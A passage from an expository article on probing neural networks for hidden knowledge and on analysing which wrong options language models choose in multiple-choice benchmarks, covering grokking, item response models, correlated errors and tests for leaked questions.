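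The last layer also computes one weighted sum per class, so these directions can serve as its weights. Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced the original weights with them and set the biases to zero, which made the network give the same answers as the linear probe on its last hidden layer. In most cases its accuracy on held-out pictures rose without further training, and its accuracy on the noisy training labels fell to roughly the share of those labels that were correct. When they made the same change at epoch 40 and resumed training on the noisy labels, much of the improvement usually disappeared.

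This is better evidence than the probe's accuracy alone, because it shows that one new layer of the usual kind is enough to use the information. It doesn't show that the original network used that information. The method also failed for ResNet-18, whose later layers were no better than its output, and made that network worse at low levels of shuffling.

The result depends on the choice of probe as well. An ordinary linear probe, trained to predict the noisy labels, often lost accuracy along with the network's output. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that the probe also learned to fit the wrong labels. Someone who tried only this probe might have concluded that the network had lost the ability.

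These experiments count only the top answer. The correct class may often have ranked second, in which case the output ranking would have shown part of the ability that accuracy missed. The last part of training may stop knowledge from affecting a network's top answer without removing it from the probabilities, so it is worth checking the rank of the correct class before using a probe.

### Hidden facts in language models

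A study of language models did compare whole rankings. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers to a question:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer)

A model has full knowledge of the fact if K is 1. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use its activations. Gekhman and colleagues call knowledge hidden if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

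They tested three external scores: the probability that the model writes the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it. The internal score came from a linear probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations for a question and an answer.

One question in the study asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The candidate answers for the model Gemma 2 9B included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The model was most likely to write "BMW", with a probability of 0.761, followed by "Volvo" with 0.012, while "Volvo Buses" had almost no probability. Ranking the answers by these probabilities put the correct answer first in three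 of the eight pairs. Asking the model to check each answer did so in five pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

The full test had about 1,700 questions for each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because such answers are hard to guess and usually unambiguous. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues took the model's most likely answer, sampled 1,000 more, and added the true answer if it was missing. Another language model marked the answers. A manual check of 1,080 of its decisions put its accuracy above 99%, though most of the answers were easy to mark.

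The probe gave a higher K than any external score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. In a smaller test with 200 sampled answers per question, a model with 32 billion parameters had a gap of 12.5%. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

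The practical benefit was smaller than you would expect from these figures. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probability gave 22.3% accuracy on average, and choosing the one the probe scored highest gave 23.7%. Adding the true answer to the list whenever the model had not produced it raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%.

Gekhman and colleagues guarded against the probe learning facts itself in several ways. The people, products and works in the probe's training questions did not appear in the test questions. The researchers used a separate set of examples to choose which layer to probe. They also trained classifiers on the text alone, using word frequencies or the average of the model's input embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer). On a balanced test, where guessing would score 50%, these classifiers scored between 49.1% and 50.9%,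 while the probe scored 64.0%. The probe therefore depended on something the model computed from the text.

The comparison still favours the probe, which was trained on 2,000 questions with marked answers, while the external scores had no training. A classifier trained to combine several output probabilities would have been a fairer baseline and might have narrowed the gap.

### Whether the facts are really hidden

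Newer work disputes how much of this knowledge is missing from the output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested models on statements whose truth could be determined exactly. The simplest score taken from the output was the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no". It reached between 0.887 and 0.980 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A probe added 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters but only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. Although the models ranked the statements well, they often gave wrong answers because they switched from "no" to "yes" at the wrong point.

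A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a question doesn't change the order of the answers, and K depends only on that order. A stronger challenge to their result is that, when models wrote their own answers, a classifier using ten surface features of the answer did at least as well as a probe on new data. The text classifiers in *Inside-Out* performed at chance, but they used different features, so they don't fully rule out surface features as an explanation for the gap.

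The same facts may also appear in the output when the question changes. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts, with ten questions about each. The models were worse at answering questions that reversed the direction of a fact, but no worse at recognising the right answer to them among several options. A better prompt may therefore bring out knowledge that seems to exist only in the inner layers. If so, a weak version of the completeness reading could still hold, in which the outputs on many different questions show what the model knows. The version that matters in practice would still fail, because the probabilities for one wording of a question can miss a fact.

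*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test that doesn't require training a probe. It supplies the first token of the correct answer and lets the model write the rest. Since this gives away part of the answer, the test also supplies first tokens of wrong answers that are of the same type and equally probable beforehand. If the model completes the correct answer much more often than the wrong ones, the fact was probably already stored in the model.

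When a probe is necessary, a second model can serve as a control. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trains probes to predict from a question alone whether a given model will answer it correctly, using either that model's own activations or those of other models. If another model's activations work equally well, the probe may only be detecting that some questions are easier than others. Predicting success is also different from ranking answers, because a model can represent that it is unsure about the Volvo B58 without representing anything about who makes it.

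### Delayed generalisation

A hidden ability is easier to see in modular addition, which Behrens and Zdeborová also used, because researchers have worked out the method the network uses. Grokking is the long delay between fitting the training sums and being able to do new ones.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained the same kind of network on the same share of the sums, with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. It could do almost all the unseen sums after about 10,000 epochs. By analysing the finished network, they found that it treats each number as a rotation around a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. For the sum a + b, its logit for an answer c is approximately

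logit of c = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The sum runs over five values of k, called frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weight αₖ sets how much each one contributes. All five cosines reach their maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer, but their values usually differ when c is wrong. This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits.

It also determines the order of the wrong answers. With equal weights, the correct answer scores 5, an answer that is wrong by 1 scores about −2.0, and one that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4. This order comes from a rule that works for every sum, so a model can generalise perfectly even when its ranking of wrong answers looks meaningless to people who expect near misses to rank highly.

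Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to measure how far the rule had developed at earlier stages. The restricted loss is the network's error when they keep only the part of the logits that follows the rule. The excluded loss is its error on the training sums when they remove the five frequencies. Removing them should greatly increase the error of a network that relies on the rule, but barely change the error of one that has only memorised its answers.

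| Epochs | Loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For about 8,000 epochs, the network was learning the rule, but its performance on unseen sums stayed poor because memorised answers still dominated the output. Performance improved suddenly when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

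Nanda and colleagues calculated both losses from the logits, so the output contained traces of the rule all along. To calculate the restricted loss, they needed the logits for all 12,769 sums and the frequencies to look for, which they had found by studying the weights and activations of the finished network. Accuracy on unseen sums would not have revealed the rule, and probably neither would any simple score for the order of the wrong answers.

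When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions in the activations that this rule depends on, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability (4.73). Keeping only those directions halved the original loss. This is stronger evidence that the network uses the rule than a probe could provide, because a probe shows only that information is present, not that the network needs it.

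Nanda and colleagues could measure the growth of the rule only after they had found it in the finished network, and they could not predict when the improvement would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, finds that researchers still usually derive such measures from a finished network and apply them to earlier stages. It describes grokking as the setting where this has been demonstrated most completely. Most practical models are larger and do many things at once, and nobody has worked out how they do them in this much detail.

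### When to use a probe

Flat probabilities over the wrong answers are usually not a reason to probe a model's internal layers. Label smoothing and large models both produce them, and a suitable temperature may show that the model still ranks the wrong answers sensibly. For a language model, it is easier to reword the question or ask the model to check each answer than to probe it.

When a model ranks wrong answers in a disordered way, probing its internal layers is worthwhile if there is some reason to think it has learned more than its output shows. The clearest case is a network that has fitted nearly all its training labels, including some known to be wrong, and ranks the wrong answers on held-out pictures no better than lists shuffled within each class. If an earlier checkpoint is available, researchers should test its output first. A small network trained with weight decay on a task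 with an exact rule may also be in the middle of grokking, and training it for longer could show whether it is.

A low score against human votes is a weaker reason, because the output may already be showing a real pattern that people don't use.

The probe should be simple, and the layer should be chosen using a separate set of held-out examples. The probe's accuracy should be compared with at least three others: the accuracy of the model's output, of the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, and of the same probe on the raw input. Suppose the output gets 30% of the held-out pictures right, a probe on the trained network gets 70%, and a probe on the untrained copy gets 65%. The probe on the trained network beats the output by 40 points, but only the 5-point difference between the two probes is evidence of something the network learned.

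The subspace probe also gives an angle for every class, so it ranks the wrong answers too. Second-best accuracy and shuffling within classes work on this ranking as they do on the output. If the probe ranks the wrong answers better than the output does, and better than a probe on the untrained copy, the disorder in the output came at least partly from the final layers. If the probe does no better than the output, the network may have learned nothing more, or it may have learned more in a form that this probe cannot detect.

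## Applying the test to language models and multiple-choice questions

A language model can rank the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, called distractors, by probability. Question writers usually design each distractor to attract people who make a particular mistake, so the model's probabilities could show which mistakes it tends to make. But unlike an image classifier, a language model has no output reserved for each option, so the probabilities depend on how the researcher asks for them. The model may also have seen the questions in training.

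### Getting a probability for each option

In the most common method, the researcher labels the options A to D, tells the model to answer with only a letter, and applies the softmax to the logits of the four letters at the position where the answer would begin.

The alternative is to score the full text of each option, a calculation that Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens, one after another. Dividing by the total for all the options makes the results sum to one:

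P(option k) = p(text of k) / Σⱼ p(text of j)

This method penalises long options, because each extra token multiplies the option's probability by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a two-token option gets 0.25 and a six-token option gets about 0.016. Dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens gives both options the same score, but it favours long options whose last tokens are easy to predict, such as "United States of America". An option's wording also affects its score, as it did for "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" in the question about the B58.

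Letters avoid these problems, but a model may favour option A whatever it contains. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) asked each question four times, so that every option appeared once in every position, and averaged the probabilities. Averaging the logits would remove a constant preference exactly. If a model always adds 1.5 to the logit for A, each option receives the extra 1.5 in one of the four prompts, so the gaps between the averages stay the same. Neither average fully removes a preference that changes with the question, such as choosing A when unsure.

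*Look at the Text* (2024) explains that early language models followed instructions so poorly that ranking the options by probability was the practical way to get an answer. Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes these probabilities harder to interpret, because an assistant may begin with a polite phrase or a refusal instead of a letter. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first-token probabilities of such models badly misrepresented the answers they wrote, and depended more than those answers did on the prompt's format and the position of the options. A strict prompt probably helps. In Song and Park's *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), at least 99.9% of the outputs were valid when three assistants were told to output only a letter. A researcher can check for a mismatch by letting the model write its answer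 and counting how often that answer matches the most probable letter.

Säuberli and colleagues found that large assistants also tend to put almost all the probability on one option, so comparing their probabilities with people's choices requires a higher temperature.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. For these models, the first-token probabilities show what the model would answer without reasoning. After the reasoning, one letter usually has nearly all the probability, because the model has already reached an answer in the text. To measure how often the model reaches each answer when it reasons, the researcher has to run it many times.

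### When only sampled answers are available

Repeated sampling also works for models that return only text. The researcher asks the same question many times, with the options in a new random order each time, and counts the answers. With 100 answers, an option that the model chooses 10% of the time will usually have a count between 4 and 16. An option that it chooses 1% of the time will be missing from 37% of samples of this size. The counts can therefore show which distractor the model chooses most often, but not the order of the rare ones.

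Even when the counts are too small for a ranking, they can show whether the wrong answers cluster. Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, proposed a measure for school classes. If a share p of the answers is correct and the rest fall equally on D distractors, the wrong answers contribute an entropy of

dH = −(1 − p) log₂((1 − p) / D)

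The observed wrong answers contribute −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ to the entropy, where pᵢ is the share of all answers that went to distractor i. Suppose 20 students answer a question with four distractors and four get it right. If the other 16 split evenly among the distractors, this contribution is 1.86 bits, and if they all choose the same one, it is 0.26 bits. On the questions in a standard mechanics test where wrong answers clustered most, most of those answers matched a misconception that earlier interviews had documented.

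The same calculation can describe one model's preferences, using 20 of its answers, or what 20 models share, using one answer from each. A few random answers can look clustered by chance, although Diener and colleagues present the method as independent of sample size. With four distractors, four random wrong answers are all different only 9% of the time. The test should therefore compare the observed entropy with that of simulated random answers as well as that of a perfectly even split.

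### Scoring every option

*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) is a large study of how language models choose among distractors. It tested 189 models on 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks, or standard question sets, which included medical exams, school science and reading comprehension. The models were released from February 2019 to May 2026, and the open ones had 70 million to 235 billion parameters. The questions had 2 to 10 options, with an average of 5.8. Fei and colleagues used the first-token probabilities of the option letters, without letting the models reason first. Some commercial services return only the 20 most probable tokens, so the study assigned zero probability to any option missing from that list.

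They analysed the probabilities with the nominal response model, which R. Darrell Bock published in 1972 for tests taken by people. It gives each test taker an ability θ, and each option k a slope aₖ and an intercept cₖ:

P(option k) = exp(aₖθ + cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼθ + cⱼ)

The nominal response model is a softmax in which each option's logit is a linear function of ability. The intercept sets how attractive the option is to a test taker of average ability, and the slope sets how that changes as ability rises. In one science question whose answer is "the Sun", language models with partial knowledge tend to choose "Saturn". Right-or-wrong scoring treats "Saturn" like any other mistake, while the nominal response model fits a separate curve for how likely it is to be chosen at each level of ability.

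Fei and colleagues added three corrections for each language model: its general confidence (in effect, a temperature), its preference for certain answer positions, and its pattern of guessing when a question is too hard for it. They then compared the estimated abilities of 48 models with the Arena leaderboard of July 2026, which ranks models by people's votes on their answers to open-ended requests.

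| Method | Rank correlation with Arena |
|---|---|
| Nominal response model, all probabilities | 0.766 |
| Nominal response model, chosen option only | 0.831 |
| Accuracy | 0.866 |
| Best right-or-wrong model | 0.885 |
| Nominal response model with the three corrections | 0.920 |

Without the corrections, using the distractors gave a worse ranking than accuracy alone. The extra probabilities apparently reflect a language model's confidence and habits as much as its ability, so the analysis has to separate them. The lead over the best right-or-wrong model is also modest, and the comparison covers only 48 language models.

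Predicting individual answers is a more direct test. For pairs of language model and question that Fei and colleagues left out of the fitting, the corrected version predicted the chosen option 70.7% of the time. The best right-or-wrong model reached 64.3% when it filled in the wrong options by popularity. So which wrong option is chosen depends on the language model as well as on the question.

Fei and colleagues also estimated ability from wrong answers alone. They fitted the slopes and intercepts on four fifths of the language models, then estimated the ability of the remaining models from the distractors they had chosen. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the ranking from all the responses, compared with 0.979 for right-or-wrong data. This is impressive, but the correlation may not come entirely from which distractors the models chose. A strong model misses mostly hard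 questions, so the list of questions it got wrong is also evidence of its ability, and this affects the estimate unless the calculation treats each answer as known to be wrong. The ranking from all the responses also used the same wrong answers, which raises the correlation a little.

### Where the extra information comes from

Fisher information measures how precisely a response reveals ability. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information from all the questions. Fei and colleagues found that knowing which distractor a model chose adds an average of 101% to the information in a right-or-wrong score, with a gain on every benchmark. One question scored by option therefore gives about as much information as two scored right or wrong, which cuts the standard error by about 29% for the same number of questions.

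The gain follows from the formula for the option probabilities. Fisher information is the average squared rate at which the logarithm of the response's probability changes with ability. For option k, this rate is aₖ − ā, where ā is the average of the slopes, weighted by the options' probabilities. The information in the full response is therefore the variance of the slopes:

I(full) = Σₖ P(k) (aₖ − ā)²

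Right-or-wrong scoring merges all the distractors into one response. The merged response behaves like a single option whose slope is the distractors' average slope, weighted by how often the model chooses each one. Let P be the probability of the correct option, a_c its slope, and a_w the average slope of the distractors. The variance of two values is then

I(right or wrong) = P(1 − P)(a_c − a_w)²

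A variance always splits into a part between groups and a part within them. The group with the correct option has only one member, so it has no variance of its own. The rest comes from the distractors:

I(added) = (1 − P) × variance of the slopes among the distractors

Fei and colleagues write the total as the right-or-wrong information plus an extra term. This formula follows from their option probabilities, and the extra term cannot be negative because neither a probability nor a variance can be below zero.

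Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly, and the correct option has a slope of 1. When the model is wrong, it chooses the three distractors with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their slopes are 0.5, 0 and −1.

- The distractors' average slope is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.05.
- Right-or-wrong scoring gives 0.6 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.05)² = 0.217.
- The variance among the distractors is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.05² = 0.3225.
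- The distractors add 0.4 × 0.3225 = 0.129, a gain of 60%.

Fei and colleagues require each question's slopes to sum to zero, but these sum to 0.5. Subtracting 0.125 from each slope makes the sum zero and doesn't change the results, because only the differences between slopes matter.

The percentage gain is larger for hard questions. With the same slopes and shares, it is 179% if the model has a 20% chance of being right and 38% if the chance is 95%, so the average of 101% depends partly on how hard the questions were for these models. The gain is zero for a question with one distractor. It is also zero if all the distractors have the same slope, because then the choice between them doesn't depend on ability.

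### Why ability is not yet generalisation

The ability θ is the single number that best explains a model's answers to these questions. A distractor is informative if strong and weak models choose it at different rates. It could have a useful slope because strong models share a pattern that carries over to new questions, or because they were trained on the same web pages, including pages that repeat the same mistake.

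Models share many wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed two public leaderboards that use versions of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. They counted how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
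| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection. Treating them as independent evidence for a pattern would in effect count one model twice.

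Models can agree on wrong answers more often than chance without sharing training data, since a good distractor should attract many models. Errors in the answer key can also produce this agreement. Song and Park found an MMLU question about living factors that affect a population, where the key marks "destruction of the ozone layer" as correct and a fall in the animals' food supply as wrong. Two strong models that both choose the food supply would appear to share an error, though both are right.

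The effect could be large for accurate models, which make few real mistakes. Suppose two models miss the same 6% of a benchmark's questions, and a third of those questions have wrong keys. If the models give the same answer to every question with a wrong key and choose at random among three distractors on the rest, they agree on 56% of their apparent errors. This can't explain Kim and colleagues' averages, because weak models miss far more questions than could plausibly have wrong keys, but it may partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models tested got wrong in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. All 37 models chose the same option on one of these questions, and 36 did so on six others. Someone should check the keys of such questions before drawing conclusions from the errors.

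Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models both accept the same false statement. If the models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate of shared errors is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but if the second model's error rate is 25%, it rises to 9.5%. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern with probes on 15 open models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, shared errors rose slightly,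 from 8.4% to 8.9%.

### The distractors that people choose

Students' answers provide a standard independent of the models. Säuberli and colleagues compared 18 language models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with students on 549 questions from a US national school assessment and 504 from Cambridge reading tests for learners of English. For each model and group of questions, they chose the temperature that brought the model's probabilities closest to the students' choices. They used the same questions for scoring, which favours the models.

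The models still had trouble beating a simple baseline that gives the correct option the same, higher probability on every question and splits the rest evenly among the distractors. Only a few very large models did significantly better, and only on the easiest level of the Cambridge tests. Säuberli and colleagues concluded that large models are good at finding the right answer but bad at predicting which wrong answers people will choose.

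The result is a little less clear than this conclusion suggests, because the score also covers the correct option. A model can score worse than the baseline because its confidence doesn't follow how hard students find each question. On the Cambridge level where the match was best, the correlation between the two was only 0.32 to 0.56. A score over the distractors alone, like the one for human votes on photographs, would separate this problem from a failure to predict which wrong answers students choose.

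Distractors can reveal a model's ability without matching students' mistakes, because Fei and colleagues fitted the slopes to other language models. Säuberli and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities for the correct answers were much more similar to one another than to the students' results. A child may choose a wrong date in a history test because it appeared in last week's lesson, a reason that doesn't apply to a model. As with image classifiers, a poor match with people is not evidence of memorisation.

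### Larger models and longer lists

Probabilities on wrong options first attracted attention because they complicated predictions of benchmark accuracy. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues studied five model families on twelve benchmarks to find out why accuracy was so hard to predict from the amount of computation used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability rose steadily with computation, with a correlation above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. After they divided that probability by the total for all the options, only about 40% of the questions had such a correlation.

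Whether a model answers correctly depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that gives the correct option 0.4 and each of three distractors 0.2 answers correctly. If one distractor gets 0.5, the model answers wrongly, even with the same 0.4 on the correct option. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, for a given probability on the correct text, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. Their models had at most 13 billion parameters, so the finding doesn't describe current systems, but it is a reason not to compare two models on the raw probabilities of a few distractors.

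Song and Park more recently found a similar reason for caution. For 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, they set aside a model's top option and measured the entropy of the others, scaled so that 1 means equal probabilities and 0 means that one option has all the remaining probability. The benchmark averages followed broadly similar patterns across most models, but the entropies for individual questions did not. Between pairs of the three smaller models, the average correlation was only 0.03 to 0.18. A question may therefore have one tempting distractor for one model and several for another.

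Entropy doesn't depend on which option gets the probability, so this result can coexist with the high agreement on wrong answers. On many questions, the models also put nearly all their probability on one option, which left only tiny probabilities to compare. They ran with compressed weights, which may have distorted those probabilities more. Kim and colleagues used only questions that both models got wrong, where each model's top choice is a distractor.

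Adding distractors makes errors more common. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Lee and Son (2026) asked models to find the one misspelt or wrongly spaced sentence in a list of Korean sentences. They used 30 such sentences and tested each one 1,000 times at every list length, with new distractors and a new order each time. The table shows the results for the harder set of distractors. The last column gives the share of the models' answers that were in the first ten positions, minus the share of correct answers in those positions.

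| Model | Accuracy, 4 options | Accuracy, 100 options | Extra answers in first ten positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 98.8% | 85.7% | 2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 3 points |
| A.X 4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 1 point |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 53 points |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 81.2% | 14.0% | 31 points |

Lee and Son take the falls in accuracy as a sign that short lists overstate what models know. But even a small chance of choosing each distractor adds up over 99 of them. If each one independently had a 0.4% chance of beating the correct answer, accuracy would be 98.8% with 4 options and 67% with 100, a bigger fall than Gemini 3 Pro's. The last column is better evidence that behaviour changed. HyperCLOVA X and EXAONE often chose an early option when the list was long, so a ranking of their wrong answers would mostly reflect position.

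The design also lets researchers learn about distractors from answers alone. Lee and Son redrew and reshuffled the list each time, so if a model often chose the same sentence from many different positions, it must have done so because of the sentence's content. However, the evidence comes from a single spelling task and may not carry over to questions that require knowledge or reasoning.

### Leaked questions

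Held-out questions are hard to find for language models, because most benchmarks have been on the web for years, often with their answers. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found leaked questions in six benchmarks, at rates from 1% to 47%. The leaks significantly raised scores on ARC and on HellaSwag, in which models choose how a scene continues, but had little effect on MMLU. As with copied images, leaks could affect the probabilities of wrong options in ways that accuracy doesn't show. If a model has memorised a question together with its options, it may give the original wrong options a higher probability than new ones that are just as plausible.

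*Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for data contamination that needs no access to the training data. The researcher hides one wrong option, shows the model the question, the correct answer and the other options, and asks it to supply the hidden one. Someone who knows the subject can answer the question, but that knowledge rarely determines the exact wording of a wrong option. A model that reproduces the hidden option has therefore probably seen the question before.

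Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, ran this test on six models with 513 MMLU questions. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option word for word 14.2% of the time. The study's headline figure is 72.5% because it also counts answers that shared at least half their words with the hidden option, and cases in which the model restored a missing word in the question. Someone who had never seen the question could often guess that word from context.

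DeepSeek-R1 never reproduced an option exactly, but it reached the required overlap on 76.6% of the questions. Reddy M and Karmakar see this as a special kind of memory. It might equally reflect the model's style, because a long answer is more likely to include the right words.

A model can match the hidden option exactly by guessing. If the visible options are "1 only", "2 only" and "both 1 and 2", the hidden one is probably "neither 1 nor 2". Testing models on new questions shows how often this happens. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) gave the hidden-option test to three models on newly generated questions about machine learning and finance. The models succeeded far less often than on older benchmarks, but they still succeeded sometimes, perhaps because some sets of options follow a pattern. The evidence for leakage is therefore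 the difference in success rate between old and new questions of the same kind.

Rewording the questions is another check, because a model that relies on remembered text should do worse when the words change. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o reword 100 questions, and average accuracy over the six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. But GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 67.7%, while Llama 3.3's fell from 77.1% to 63.5%. With only 100 questions, each figure is uncertain by almost 10 points either way. The rewording may also have changed how hard some questions were, or favoured GPT-4o because it wrote the new versions.

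### A test with rewritten questions and new distractors

Testing whether a model's wrong answers follow a general pattern requires distractors that mean the same thing in different questions. Shuffling within classes worked for photographs because every picture had the same ten labels, but in an exam, "Saturn" may be an option only once. A researcher can instead write distractors that each represent a kind of mistake, and use the same kinds in every question.

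For example, one question asks what a £40 shirt costs after a 25% rise. The answer is £50, and the distractors are £65 (adding £25 instead of 25%), £10 (giving only the increase) and £30 (subtracting the increase). A new question asks what a £60 coat costs after a 20% rise. The answer is £72, and the same three mistakes give the distractors £80, £12 and £48. If a model ranks £65 first among the wrong answers to the old question and £80 first among those to the new one, it has favoured the same mistake twice. It cannot have memorised £80 from the new question, because nobody had written that question before.

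The full procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a few hundred questions that the model often gets wrong, and check the answer keys by hand.
2. List three or four kinds of mistake, and make sure that each question has one distractor for each kind. Record which is which before testing any model.
3. Reword each question without changing its options. Someone other than the tested model should write the new version, and another person should check that the answer is still correct.
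4. Write a new question of the same type with new numbers or facts, and new distractors for the same mistakes. Keep it offline until the test is over.
5. Get the option probabilities for all three versions, with every option in every position, or sample at least 100 answers to each version in random orders.
6. For each question, record which kind of mistake ranks first among the wrong options. Count how often the original agrees with the reworded version and with the new question.
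7. Shuffle the new questions among the originals and count again, to find how much agreement comes from one mistake being popular everywhere.
8. Show the model the options without the questions, and repeat the count.
9. Run the hidden-option test on the original and the new questions.

With three kinds of mistake, a random ranking would agree a third of the time. For 200 pairs of questions, chance could move this by about 6.5 percentage points either way. Agreement above that range means the preference carries over to the new questions, which the model has never seen. If shuffling doesn't lower the agreement, the model favours the same kind of mistake in every question, which is a cruder pattern.

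The eighth step guards against preferences that have nothing to do with the question. In the price example, adding 25 instead of 25% gives the largest number, so a model that gives large numbers higher probability whatever the question would seem to favour that mistake. The options can also contain clues to the correct answer. When Song and Park hid the questions, their models still chose the correct option 58% of the time on HellaSwag and 40.5% on ARC, where guessing gives about 25%.

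New distractors also have to be tempting. When Song and Park replaced the wrong options with names of unrelated cities, accuracy rose to at least 98.5% on all four benchmarks, which left almost no errors to study. The replacement also gave some questions a second reasonable answer, such as "Tokyo" for a question about where people would go to try blowfish. A few people should therefore answer the new questions before any model does.

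If the model favours the same mistakes in the original and reworded questions but not in the new ones, its preferences depend on particular numbers or facts, and it may have memorised them. Memorisation is more likely if the model also does well on the hidden-option test for the original questions but not for the new ones. If rewording alone changes the ranking, the preferences depend on the exact wording, and the original ranking is weak evidence of what the model has learned.
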